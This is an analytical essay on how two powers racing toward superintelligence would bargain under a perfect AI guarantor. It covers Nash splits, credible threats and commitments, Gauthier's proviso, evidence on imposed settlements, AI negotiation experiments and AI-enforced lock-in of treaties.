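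Suppose the two powers stop racing while they negotiate. Each keeps its 10 units during the talks, and walking out would restart the race. If they are equally patient, their bargaining positions are now the same, and the predicted split is even. The leader's 90 per cent chance of winning would matter only if racing were worth more to it than the 5,000 units it gets from an even split, and racing is worth 3,981. The leader could threaten to walk out unless it gets 8,850 units, but carrying out the threat would mean giving up 5,000 units for a gamble it values less.

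If the race continues during the talks, a split of 8,850 to 1,150 is the better prediction. So a pause could be worth thousands of units to the follower even if it didn't change the odds, and a leader that understood this might refuse to pause. A pause also helps the follower less as the leader's advantage grows. At 99 per cent, the leader would insist on at least 9,120 units whether or not the race had stopped.

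### Adding a threat

Now suppose the odds are even again, the race is still going on, and the leader can make defeat much worse for the follower without losing anything itself. If it wins, it can leave the follower with 0.01 of a unit instead of 1. To the follower, the chance of winning or losing the race is now worth only 10 guaranteed units instead of 100, while to the leader it is still worth 100. Nash's rule moves the split from 5,000 each to about 5,950 for the leader and 4,050 for the follower.

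The leader has gained 950 units from a threat it will never carry out if the follower signs. If the follower could make the same threat, racing would be worth 10 units to each of them and the split would be even again, although both would suffer more if the talks failed.

A threat to make defeat a hundred times worse takes less from the follower than a genuine rise in the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which takes 2,360 units. A court or guarantor that looked only for threats could therefore remove them all and still leave most of the inequality in place.

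The follower also has to believe the threat. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargains that involve threats. In his game, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the usual rule then divides the gains. Binmore doubts that the game applies when nothing holds the parties to those commitments. A leader that had already won would have little reason to carry out a threat to ruin the follower, and the follower might know this.

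### The dispute over the starting point

Some philosophers think that moral and political rules have authority because rational people would agree to them. But what people would agree to depends on what happens if they don't, so these theories need a starting point for the bargaining. The economist John Harsanyi used the *threat point*, where each side carries out the threat that serves it best in the bargaining. Another economist, James Buchanan, used the outcome where each side pursues its own interests without an agreement.

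The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejected both in *Morals by Agreement*. He thought the starting point must exclude any advantage gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the *proviso* and adapted it from Nozick's reading of Locke, who said that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

In the race, Harsanyi's starting point would count the leader's threat to leave the follower with 0.01 of a unit. Buchanan's would not, because a leader that wasn't bargaining would have no reason to leave the follower with so little, but it would still count the race itself. Buchanan's starting point is therefore close to Elhauge's world without threats, and it treats the leader's head start as a fair advantage in bargaining.

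Gauthier's proviso clearly rules out the threat as well. Its implications for the race are less clear and depend on what the follower would have had otherwise. Gauthier, as quoted in *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990), judges whether one person has worsened another's situation by comparing it with what the other could have expected if the first had been absent. Failing to help someone does not count as worsening their situation. The proviso also allows people to worsen someone else's situation when they must do so to avoid worsening their own.

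If the leader had never existed, the follower would have had no rival and could presumably have taken all 10,000 units, so the leader makes the follower far worse off by winning. But the leader can say the same about the follower, and can add that it raced only to avoid losing. That is a reasonable excuse for racing, but a weaker one for keeping everything after the race, when the follower is no longer a danger. The deeper problem is that the test treats the whole prize as each side's starting point, and they cannot both have it.

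A more workable approach is to start from what each side has now. Gauthier also required that each stage of people's dealings leave everyone with at least as much as they could expect from the stage before. A winner that cut the follower from 10 units to 1 would break this rule, but could remedy that by giving back 9 units. It could keep the remaining 9,991, because the rule does not require it to make the follower better off. This reading would hardly change the bargain. If the loser is guaranteed 10 units and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the Nash split is about 8,790 to 1,210.

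The proviso matters much more if trying to win control of nearly everything is itself a breach. Neither side could then use its chance of winning to bargain for more. Each would start with its 10 units, and the split would be even whatever each side's odds of winning.

| Starting point | Split at even odds | Split if the leader's chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: threats count | 5,950 to 4,050 | 9,220 to 780 |
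| Buchanan: the race counts, threats do not | 5,000 to 5,000 | 8,850 to 1,150 |
| Gauthier, if a winner need only leave the loser its 10 units | 5,000 to 5,000 | 8,790 to 1,210 |
| Gauthier, if racing for control is a breach | 5,000 to 5,000 | 5,000 to 5,000 |

The table uses Nash's rule throughout and lets only the leader make the threat, so that the starting points are easy to compare. Gauthier's rule instead measures each side's concession against the most it could have hoped for, and minimizes the larger concession. From Buchanan's starting point at 90 per cent, it would give the follower about 1,510 units instead of 1,150. Changing the rule helps the follower a little, while a strong reading of the proviso more than quadruples its share.

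Binmore objects that Gauthier's reasons for the proviso seem ad hoc. Gauthier dismissed threats partly because rational people would never carry them out, but Binmore replies that even threats nobody carries out affect what people agree to. He is surely right, as the 950 units show, provided the threats are credible. But this is an objection to Gauthier's prediction, and it does not show that a fair agreement should reward the party that can do more damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes John Rawls's description of the principle that would result, "to each according to his threat advantage", which Rawls did not think could be a principle of justice.

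The proviso gives people rights before they have agreed to anything, and Lehning asks why those rights should not need agreement too. This objection is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped to settle the treaty by consent alone. Wertheimer's account of coercion had the same problem. Gauthier also argued that people are unlikely to keep agreements that start from an unfair position, but perfect enforcement would make them keep such agreements anyway.

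On balance, the proviso gives a good reason to ignore the leader's threat and a much less certain reason to ignore its lead, unless the leader got ahead by something like sabotaging the follower's laboratories.

### When one side bargains better

These calculations assume that both sides already bargain as well as anyone could, so they leave out differences in negotiating skill. Those differences would be harder to ignore if governments let AI systems negotiate for them, because one side's system might be much more capable than the other's.

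Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a small version of this in December 2025. The company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget and an AI agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. The agents traded without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees did not know which model they had.

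The stronger agents got better terms as both sellers and buyers. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku, the weaker model, 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were colleagues trading plush toys and ping-pong balls, and few had much reason to study the prices. A government would examine a treaty far more closely, but it might have to rely on the same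 weak agent that negotiated the treaty.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini in 480 of the negotiations, with each model as the seller in half of them. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, the weaker buyer got 35 per cent of the joint profit. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52 per cent. As a seller, GPT-5.2 did better mostly by holding out longer.

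Patience affected the split of profit more than ability did. In the same pairings, buyers got about 67 per cent of the profit when delay cost the seller more and about 26 per cent when it cost the buyer more. Rubinstein's model predicts a difference in this direction, but the splits across the nine AI models tested were closer to even than it predicts. The stronger model's advantage was also unreliable when the two sides used models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the experiment, kept only 27 per cent of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

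So a more capable system does not always get the larger share. But the gap between these models was modest, and a leader close to superintelligence might have an adviser that surpassed the follower's by much more. If so, the follower could get fewer than 1,150 units even when it would have received that much based on the odds alone.

Liang and Xu gave both sides the same no-deal outcome, so their experiment cannot show how well AI agents use a stronger position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied that position, giving some agents good alternatives to a deal and plenty of time, and others poor alternatives and a deadline. The agents, which were older models, mostly ignored the difference. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and agents tended to concede more when strong than when weak. A follower using such an agent might do better than Nash's rule predicts against an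 equally naive opponent. But against a leader whose system took the odds into account, the follower might hold out for terms it could not get and end up in the race.

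## How certain enforcement changes what the parties demand and threaten

Nash's rule describes deals that both parties are sure to keep. Great powers have never had that assurance, and a guarantor that provided it would change their bargaining before anyone signed. The follower would have more reason to accept a treaty, because it could rely on the leader's promises. But both sides would have more reason to fight over terms they could never reopen, and either might use the guarantor to make its threats believable.

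### Why a losing power may attack now

Suppose the leader is certain to win if the race continues, but the follower can still attack. War would destroy half of the 10,000 units at stake. The follower would have a one-in-five chance of winning what remained, and the loser would keep 1 unit. On the logarithmic scale in Forethought's model, war is worth as much to the follower as a guaranteed 5.5 units or so, and as much to the leader as about 910. Both would do far better under a treaty that gave the follower 500 units and the leader 9,500. But once the leader had won the race, nothing would stop it from taking the 500 units back, so the follower may prefer to gamble on war.

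In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained preventive wars in this way. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, applies Fearon's model to two sides that repeatedly divide a resource while one of them grows stronger, and gives the condition for war as

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising side's chance of winning a war today, p₂ is its chance later, c is the cost of fighting to the declining side, and δ is the probability of another round. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so almost any shift in power is enough to cause a war. The longer the future, the more the declining side stands to lose from the bad terms it expects later.

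Tingley tested this on students playing for money. After the first round, the rising side's chance of winning a fight went from 30 to 70 per cent. The model predicted that the declining side would accept a suitable first offer if the chance of another round was 30 per cent and would fight if it was 70 per cent. Once the players had some experience, they rejected 51 per cent of first offers when another round was unlikely and 63 per cent when it was likely, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For offers of at least half the resource, the figures were 45 and 61 per cent, and that difference was significant. A higher chance of another round did make fights more common, but by much less than the model predicted.

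In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell finds the same difficulty behind coups and long civil wars. A rising side can credibly offer at most everything it has today, plus whatever the other side could still win by fighting tomorrow. If the declining side could win more than that by fighting at once, no credible offer will satisfy it. Even a well-meaning leader has this problem, because it can hand over the 10 units it owns now but not galaxies it does not yet control.

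Powell notes that the problem becomes easier when the stronger side can commit to giving more. A guarantor would greatly raise that amount, because the leader could sign away part of its future winnings and the follower could give up its option to attack. If a refusal would mean war, Nash's rule now predicts a split of about 7,450 units to 2,550, so the follower would exchange a gamble worth 5.5 units for a guaranteed 2,550. Even if the leader could dictate terms and offered only 6 units, the follower would be certain to receive them.

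A guarantor would also let the follower make concessions that would otherwise be too dangerous. A follower that gave up its chip factories would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it would refuse to do so unless something other than its own strength protected its share. Powell (2006) traced disputes over sources of future power to the same mechanism, using the fate of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference as an example.

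But the follower gets its 2,550 units only because it can still attack. If a night watchman like Neyman's made war impossible before the parties agreed on shares, the leader could win the race and offer nothing. The follower would therefore want one agreement to settle both the peace and the shares.

How much the follower gains also depends on how badly the leader would otherwise treat it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when a superintelligence that cares nothing for people would still refrain from taking everything they have. It might hold back if people could move to a rival. If they couldn't, a patient superintelligence would take only part of what they produced, because taking more would reduce what they produced later. It might also pay in advance for goods that people would not otherwise make. Similar reasoning could restrain a victorious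 government, but only if the follower's people still produced something it wanted. A leader with 9,999 units and machines to do its work would have little to gain from keeping the follower prosperous.

The evidence that shifting power causes wars is suggestive but not strong. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and Powell thinks the two sides are unlikely to still be uncertain about each other's strength after so long. But the best statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power pass rules that make their policies harder to undo. Powell also points out that a declining state can often slow its decline by spending more on arms. Spending would help a follower less if the leader's AI systems were already improving themselves faster than the follower could improve its own by hiring researchers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead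 to war* argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. If so, the chance to make believable promises could be the most valuable thing a guarantor offers the weaker side.

### Arguing longer over a treaty that lasts

Two states that trust each other's promises must still decide what to promise. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides this problem into two stages. In the first, the states choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, so they hold out, forgoing the benefits of a deal, until one gives in. They then carry out the chosen deal in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. In each round, either state would gain by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Each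 keeps to the deal if it cares enough about the future, knows that the other would detect cheating quickly, and expects cheating to end the cooperation.

Earlier theorists had concentrated on the second stage and decided that a longer future helps states cooperate. Fearon shows that it can also keep them from ever reaching that stage. A state that will live with a deal for decades has more to gain from getting the better one, and it loses relatively little by giving in next year instead of this year. If the states don't settle at once, the expected length of the stand-off is

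(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

on a scale where the yearly benefits of a deal add up to 1. The first state gets x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other. The two states' yearly losses without a deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. As r approaches zero, the expected delay becomes infinite.

In Fearon's example, the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and the gain over having no deal is 20 per cent larger under the better deal than under the worse one. In the slowest version of the contest, the stand-off lasts a year on average. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the same formula gives an average of ten years.

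Governments discount an agreement partly because they are impatient and partly because it may collapse, which would give the loser another chance to bargain. Certain enforcement removes only the risk of collapse. If each reason accounts for half of the 10 per cent discount, certain enforcement doubles the expected delay to two years. The delay would approach infinity only if governments were almost perfectly patient.

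Certain enforcement also makes it worth demanding more. In Fearon's second stage, very unequal deals tend to break down because the state with the worse terms has the most to gain by cheating. A weak state will accept more inequality because it suffers more without a deal, but only up to a limit, so a stronger state has little reason to hold out for terms beyond that limit. A guarantor could enforce a split of 9,990 to 10 as easily as an even one, so the leader could demand shares that it would otherwise have thought impossible to collect.

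Fearon finds a similar pattern in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. During the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments thought the terms of the trade rules were worth fighting over because they expected to have to keep them.

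Arms control is a closer parallel. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, so neither superpower could be sure of detecting violations, and they did little serious bargaining. In the 1960s, satellites solved much of the enforcement problem by making it possible to count missiles. The talks that followed were still hard, and were mostly about which weapons to count and how many each side could have.

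Fearon thinks bargaining was already the larger obstacle in the 1950s. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that America's greater military potential therefore gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out until the other side gave in. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could get. The memo supports Fearon's reading for Dulles, who expected waiting to improve the terms, but it is weaker evidence of what other American officials thought.

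Fearon could not measure how heavily governments discount the future, so he compared disputes by how long a settlement was expected to last. Governments often agree quickly on short-term matters such as intervening in currency markets, while border disputes and civil wars can continue for decades. This pattern fits his model, though both are harder to settle for other reasons too.

His model also allows only two deals, whereas two powers could divide 10,000 units in thousands of ways. If states can propose any split and know each other's position, as in Rubinstein's model of haggling, they should agree immediately. When they are uncertain about each other, bargaining theory allows either a quick settlement or a long delay. Permanent enforcement is therefore a reason to expect harder bargaining, but not necessarily a deadlock.

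In a version of the model where neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal, the state that loses less holds out longer in a stand-off and gets the terms it wants. While the race continues, that state is the leader, and its predicted share grows as its chance of winning rises. The follower should therefore settle early, while the leader can wait.

Before either side has pulled ahead, each may hope to be the one that gains from delay. This could explain why the two powers were still arguing over details when the leader emerged. An early treaty is best for whichever side ends up behind, but both have a reason to put off signing because they would have to live with its terms forever. A pause in the race would protect the follower's position during the talks but would also remove much of the pressure to finish them.

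### Binding oneself through somebody else

A negotiator can sometimes win by giving up the freedom to compromise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and won't believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

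The trick works only if the bet is legally enforceable. Even then, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling suggests that a buyer could make such a release harder to arrange by betting with many people, or that institutions might arise whose business depended on never renegotiating. A guarantor that enforced every agreement would make the trick far more reliable, because the third party could sign a second contract promising never to release the buyer, and the guarantor would enforce that too.

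A leader that wanted to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could bind itself in the same way. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race, which makes racing worth 3,981 guaranteed units to it and 2.5 to the follower. It signs a contract to forfeit 7,000 units to an ally if it ever accepts less than 9,997. It would then rather race than accept less, so the follower should accept the remaining 3 units.

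But the follower could commit first. If it bound itself to refuse anything below 6,000 units, the leader should accept 4,000, which is still slightly better than racing. The same odds could therefore produce a split of 9,997 to 3 or of 4,000 to 6,000, depending on who committed first. Schelling points out that where anyone can make absolute commitments, the first firm offer wins. If both sides commit before hearing from each other, their demands are incompatible and there is no deal. This kind of contest favours speed over military strength, but a leader with better AI advisers would probably be faster too.

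### Paying an ally to punish the victim

The same device can make a threat of harm credible, even if the leader would have no reason to carry it out after winning. Suppose the leader contracts with an ally to strip the follower of almost everything after the race unless the follower has signed the leader's treaty by then, and the leader gives up its right to cancel the contract. The ally may accept a modest fee because it expects the follower to sign, in which case the ally won't have to act.

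The leader and the ally both consented freely, and the follower is not a party to their contract. A guarantor that enforced every voluntary agreement would enforce this one, and would have to compel the ally to act even if both signatories had come to regret it. Binmore doubts whether anything holds the parties to their threats. Such a guarantor would hold them to their threats, and the leader could use this one to get a larger share.

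Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the same worry about a future in which groups with different values bargain over resources. It suggests that superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", which would allow many trades that now fail for lack of trust. But credible commitments also help extortionists. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

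People with better values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. If some people did carry out threats, the damage could be much greater. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Forethought says it has not studied the problem deeply, and the argument shows only that extortion could do this damage, not how often it would succeed.

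Threats may be harder to make credible than offers of honest trade. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on how AI systems might make binding promises, observes that trading partners will both go to some trouble to verify each other's commitments, whereas the target of a threat has no wish to help verify it. The post allows that simple automatic devices could make destructive threats credible anyway. A guarantor known to enforce every contract would weaken the target's defence further, because the threatener could publish the contract and the target would only need to see it to know that the threat was real.

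### Refusing a contract for what it promises

A guarantor need not enforce every contract. A court will not enforce an agreement to commit murder, even if the parties made it freely. The post on commitments notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up a contract binding him to kill the hostages unless someone pays the ransom. It proposes giving a central verifier some minimal rules against aggression so that nobody could use it for extortion. The guarantor could apply such a rule to the leader's contract just by reading what the ally had promised to do, without judging whether anyone's consent was valid.

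This reply seems right for contracts to attack someone. The guarantor could refuse to enforce any contract to harm outsiders for declining to sign something, and still enforce a defence pact in which an ally promises to strike back if the follower invades. A rule against all conditional violence would go too far, since it would also forbid the defence pact.

The leader could try to hide the condition. It might order a blockade for a fixed date without mentioning the treaty, keep the right to call it off, and privately tell the follower how to avoid it. But a leader that could call off the blockade for any reason would not have bound itself to go through with it. For the contract to make the threat credible, it would have to state a limit on the leader's right to cancel. The leader might word that limit indirectly, for example by allowing cancellation only if its share of future resources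 passed a certain level. A superintelligent guarantor could probably recognize the hidden condition, but it would then be judging the contract's purpose as well as its words.

Lawful pressure is harder to deal with. Suppose the ally promises to stop selling chips to the follower unless it signs. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the follower had any right to buy them, a question Wertheimer's account of coercion could not avoid. Alice might also own the animals she threatens to mistreat, so a rule that protected only other people's lives and property would not stop her. The guarantor could refuse every contract that penalises outsiders for not signing, but this would also rule out some useful ones, such as an agreement to tax imports from countries that stay outside a climate treaty.

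Schelling's bet would be allowed even under that broader rule, because it penalises only the person who makes it. The guarantor also could not easily refuse all contracts that punish a party for compromising, because these include allies' promises not to make a separate peace, which can protect weak states as well as strong ones. The guarantor would have to decide which commitments are fair tactics, and the parties might disagree about that as much as about the treaty itself.

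Forethought is also unsure whether rivals would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or whether such a system would be stable. The post on commitments is more hopeful, because extortion makes the parties worse off on average. But a power that expected to do most of the extorting might prefer to have no rule against it.

Refusing these contracts would at least prevent the guarantor from lending credibility to threats that would otherwise lack it. But a leader with a navy able to blockade the follower, and its own reasons to do so, could still threaten a blockade. If the follower signed a treaty to avoid that blockade, the treaty might only divide resources, and no rule about its content would give the guarantor a reason to refuse it.

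## Whether perfect enforcement would make coerced bargains permanent

A state that signs an unfair treaty to avoid a blockade can usually hope to get out of the treaty later, because it may grow stronger or the other side may lose interest or collapse. A superintelligence enforcing the treaty would remove most of these ways out, but reliable enforcement alone is not enough to make a bargain permanent.

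### How bad bargains end now

After Russia lost the Crimean War, the victors made it agree in 1856 to keep no navy on the Black Sea. In 1870, while France was losing a war with Prussia, Russia announced that it would no longer observe the ban. The other powers accepted this at a conference in London a few months later.

Some coerced bargains end because the stronger side collapses. In March 1918 Germany forced Soviet Russia to give up Ukraine and much of its other western territory in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. The German Empire fell that November, and the Soviet government cancelled the treaty within days. Other bargains end because the weaker side makes them too much trouble to keep. A 1903 treaty gave the United States control of the Panama Canal Zone "in perpetuity", but after deadly riots in 1964 the Americans agreed to negotiate a new one, and handed over the canal at the end of 1999.

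Several ordinary rules of private law let people out of bad bargains. Courts in English-speaking countries usually make someone who breaks a contract pay damages, and seldom order them to do what they promised. Bankruptcy cancels most debts that a person cannot pay. Creditors who wait too long lose the right to sue, generally after six years for an ordinary contract in England. None of these rules requires proof of pressure, so they help many people who could never show duress.

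Even so, coerced bargains can last a long time. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs in return for recognising its independence. France later cut the total to 90 million, but Haiti did not finish repaying the related loans until 1947.

### Why the losing side stops complying

Gauthier explains the weakness of coerced bargains with a story about masters and slaves. The masters keep the slaves at work by force, which is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. The two sides therefore agree that the masters will give up force and the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides gain from this bargain. But once the masters have given up force, the former slaves have no reason to serve, so they stop. Gauthier concludes that it is irrational to keep a bargain founded on coercion after the coercion has ended.

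*Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) sets out the more general argument behind this. Some people will keep any agreement that leaves them better off than having none. If others can tell, they will offer such people very little. People known to accept only fair terms do not invite such offers, so Gauthier thinks it rational to become one of them.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that whoever refuses unfair terms loses by it, while everyone else benefits from the deterrent without giving anything up. In Koons's simplest version, two people get 2 each if both insist on fair terms and 1 each if neither does. If only one insists, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3, so this is another Prisoners' Dilemma. Koons's solution is to refuse to deal with anyone who offers or accepts unfair terms. A guarantor might help a group of weak states by enforcing a pact among them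 to refuse unfair terms. The follower faces the leader alone, so it has nobody to form such a pact with.

A guarantor would also change the end of the masters' story by keeping the former slaves at work after they had signed to escape the whip and the masters had put their whips away. Gauthier recognised that cooperation on unfair terms can continue, but thought that it tends to be unstable and to depend on things like ideology, entrenched history and unequal technology. A perfect enforcer would be a technology that removed the instability. Insisting on fair terms could then help people only before they signed.

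Buchanan expected unfair terms to change for a different reason. In his view, people compare what they have under the existing rules with what they would expect to get if the rules broke down and everyone bargained again. Those who expect to get much more from a new bargain stop respecting the old one. Terms therefore last only if they roughly match what people would get by renegotiating.

Suppose the follower has signed a treaty that gives it 1,150 of the 10,000 units. Two generations later the powers are equally strong, and a new bargain would give each of them 5,000. Buchanan would expect the leader to give up some of the difference to keep the follower from breaking the treaty.

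On this view, a lasting bargain can be very harsh. Lehning notes that Buchanan, unlike Gauthier, held that rights come from a contract. Buchanan could therefore describe even slavery as an exchange, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they could by fighting. *Exchanges with and without the sword*, a study of his economics, argues that he could have added a right of exit, which would have distinguished bargains made under threat of force from the rest.

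Gauthier's former slaves can stop working, and Buchanan's discontented citizens can stop obeying the rules. Under perfect enforcement, the follower could do neither. Even if a new bargain would give the follower 5,000 units, the leader could ignore this because the old bargain would never break down.

### What happens after imposed settlements

If unfair bargains are as fragile as Gauthier suggested, peace should break down sooner when one side dictates the terms. Political scientists have tested this on disputes in which one state used, displayed or threatened force against another. They call a settlement "imposed" if one side dictated it and "negotiated" if both sides bargained over it. A take-it-or-leave-it treaty that gave the follower 3 units would probably count as imposed, while a split of 8,850 to 1,150 reached by haggling would count as negotiated.

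Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush found in 2003 that peace was most stable after imposed settlements, according to *Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of research on how states deter each other. They argue that the winner who imposes a settlement already has what it wants, so only the loser needs deterring. After a negotiated settlement, or none at all, both sides may still want more, so each has to deter the other.

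Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, studied the peace that followed 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. Imposed settlements were again the most stable. The outcome of the dispute, such as a victory or a stalemate, had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, found in data from 1885 to 2000 that trade made peace more secure after imposed settlements but had no overall effect after negotiated ones. The success of West Germany and Japan after 1945 does not explain this result, because both dropped out of the data after their defeat.

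Civil wars show a similar pattern. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan and Hoeffler, 2017) examines 205 periods of peace since 1990 and finds that peace was more likely to break down after negotiated settlements than after military victories, though Caplan and Hoeffler warn that statistics do not explain lasting peace very well. *Ending Civil Wars*, which covers every civil war that ended after 1940, finds the same pattern, and also that rebel victories are especially likely to secure the peace.

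Some evidence points the other way. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they came about through outside pressure, and lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently favoured one side. Werner and Yuen argue that the terms may matter more than any provisions for enforcing them, because a side that expects to do better by fighting again will be tempted to do so.

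These findings are less contradictory than they look. After a decisive victory, harsh terms may match what each side could expect from another war, so neither has much reason to start one. Outside pressure, by contrast, can end a war with terms that one side thinks it could improve by fighting. This supports Buchanan more than Gauthier. Unfair terms can last as long as the inequality of power behind them, but they are in danger once they no longer match the balance of power.

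A guarantor would remove that danger by making another war hopeless. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2019) suggests how this might work. Among ceasefires from 1914 to 2001, diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when Pechenkina compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure. Pechenkina argues that any pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but the most severe kinds make another war so damaging that the unhappy side would rather negotiate for better terms.

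Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports an even stronger effect when outsiders promise to enforce a settlement. Between 1940 and 1990, 20 per cent of civil wars ended through negotiation, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Talks to end a civil war always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides' goals or ideology, and usually failed when none did.

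These studies don't directly show how long the terms themselves last. Most measure the time until fighting starts again, and terms can end while the peace holds, as they did when Panama got its canal back. Victors are also most able to dictate terms when they are much stronger than the loser, and that strength, rather than the terms, may be what keeps the peace. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, a project to collect better data, also criticizes earlier studies for recording whether the two sides had negotiated but not whether they had settled the issue they were fighting over. A vague truce and a full settlement could therefore be counted as the same, which might make negotiation look less effective than it is. The project set out to examine the text of all 416 negotiated settlements in the data.

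The studies offer little evidence that coerced bargains soon collapse because they are coerced. Shifts in power over decades have more often saved the losers, and a guarantor would stop such shifts from mattering.

### How AI could hold terms fixed

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. The leader's treaty would fit this definition, because before they signed, either power might have ended up with almost everything, and afterwards only one division would be likely. Winning the race could fit it too, so the follower could not prevent lock-in just by refusing to sign.

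The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution:

- It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
- It gives that AI the means of enforcement, either by putting it in charge or by building all military and police AI systems to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making systems that do not.
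- It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
- As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AI to check that they still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could preserve a treaty in much the same way. Each would also have to verify that all the military and police AI systems on both sides would uphold it, which would require a way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, and that both sides would probably want some such treaties to avoid the waste of war, though not necessarily ones that last indefinitely.

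Finnveden and colleagues consider how to stop the enforcer's goals from drifting. Computers can already copy data almost without error, so the original goals could survive for billions of years. A harder problem is that an AI's goals might slowly change as it learns. Its operators could reset most systems often. For difficult questions, they could teach several fresh copies of the original the relevant facts, each in a different way, and have them discuss the answer. They could also take a majority vote among many systems to cancel out random changes.

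Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution using such methods could eliminate almost all internal drift. If most of the world's economic and military powers set one up and let it defend itself, they argue, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. It would end if it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they note that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended goals.

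These methods would remove the opportunities that losers have relied on. Russia could wait until France was distracted, but a guarantor with thousands of copies would not be. MacAskill adds that a world that had discovered nearly every possible technology would no longer have new inventions to upset the balance of power.

The checks against drift also treat any departure from the original goals as a fault, whether the AI has become corrupted or has noticed a good objection. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. Such an institution might keep out the follower's best argument that the treaty was extorted.

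### An end date, a mistake or a change of heart

A perfectly enforced bargain can still end if its terms provide for it. A guarantor that protected a fifty-year lease would also evict the tenant on the last day. Britain held most of Hong Kong's land on a 99-year lease that ran out in 1997. It gave back the whole territory, including the island and part of Kowloon, which China had ceded permanently after losing two wars, because the rest was hardly viable without the leased land and China was by then far too strong to defy. A guarantor would have made Britain return the leased land on time but would have let it keep the ceded land.

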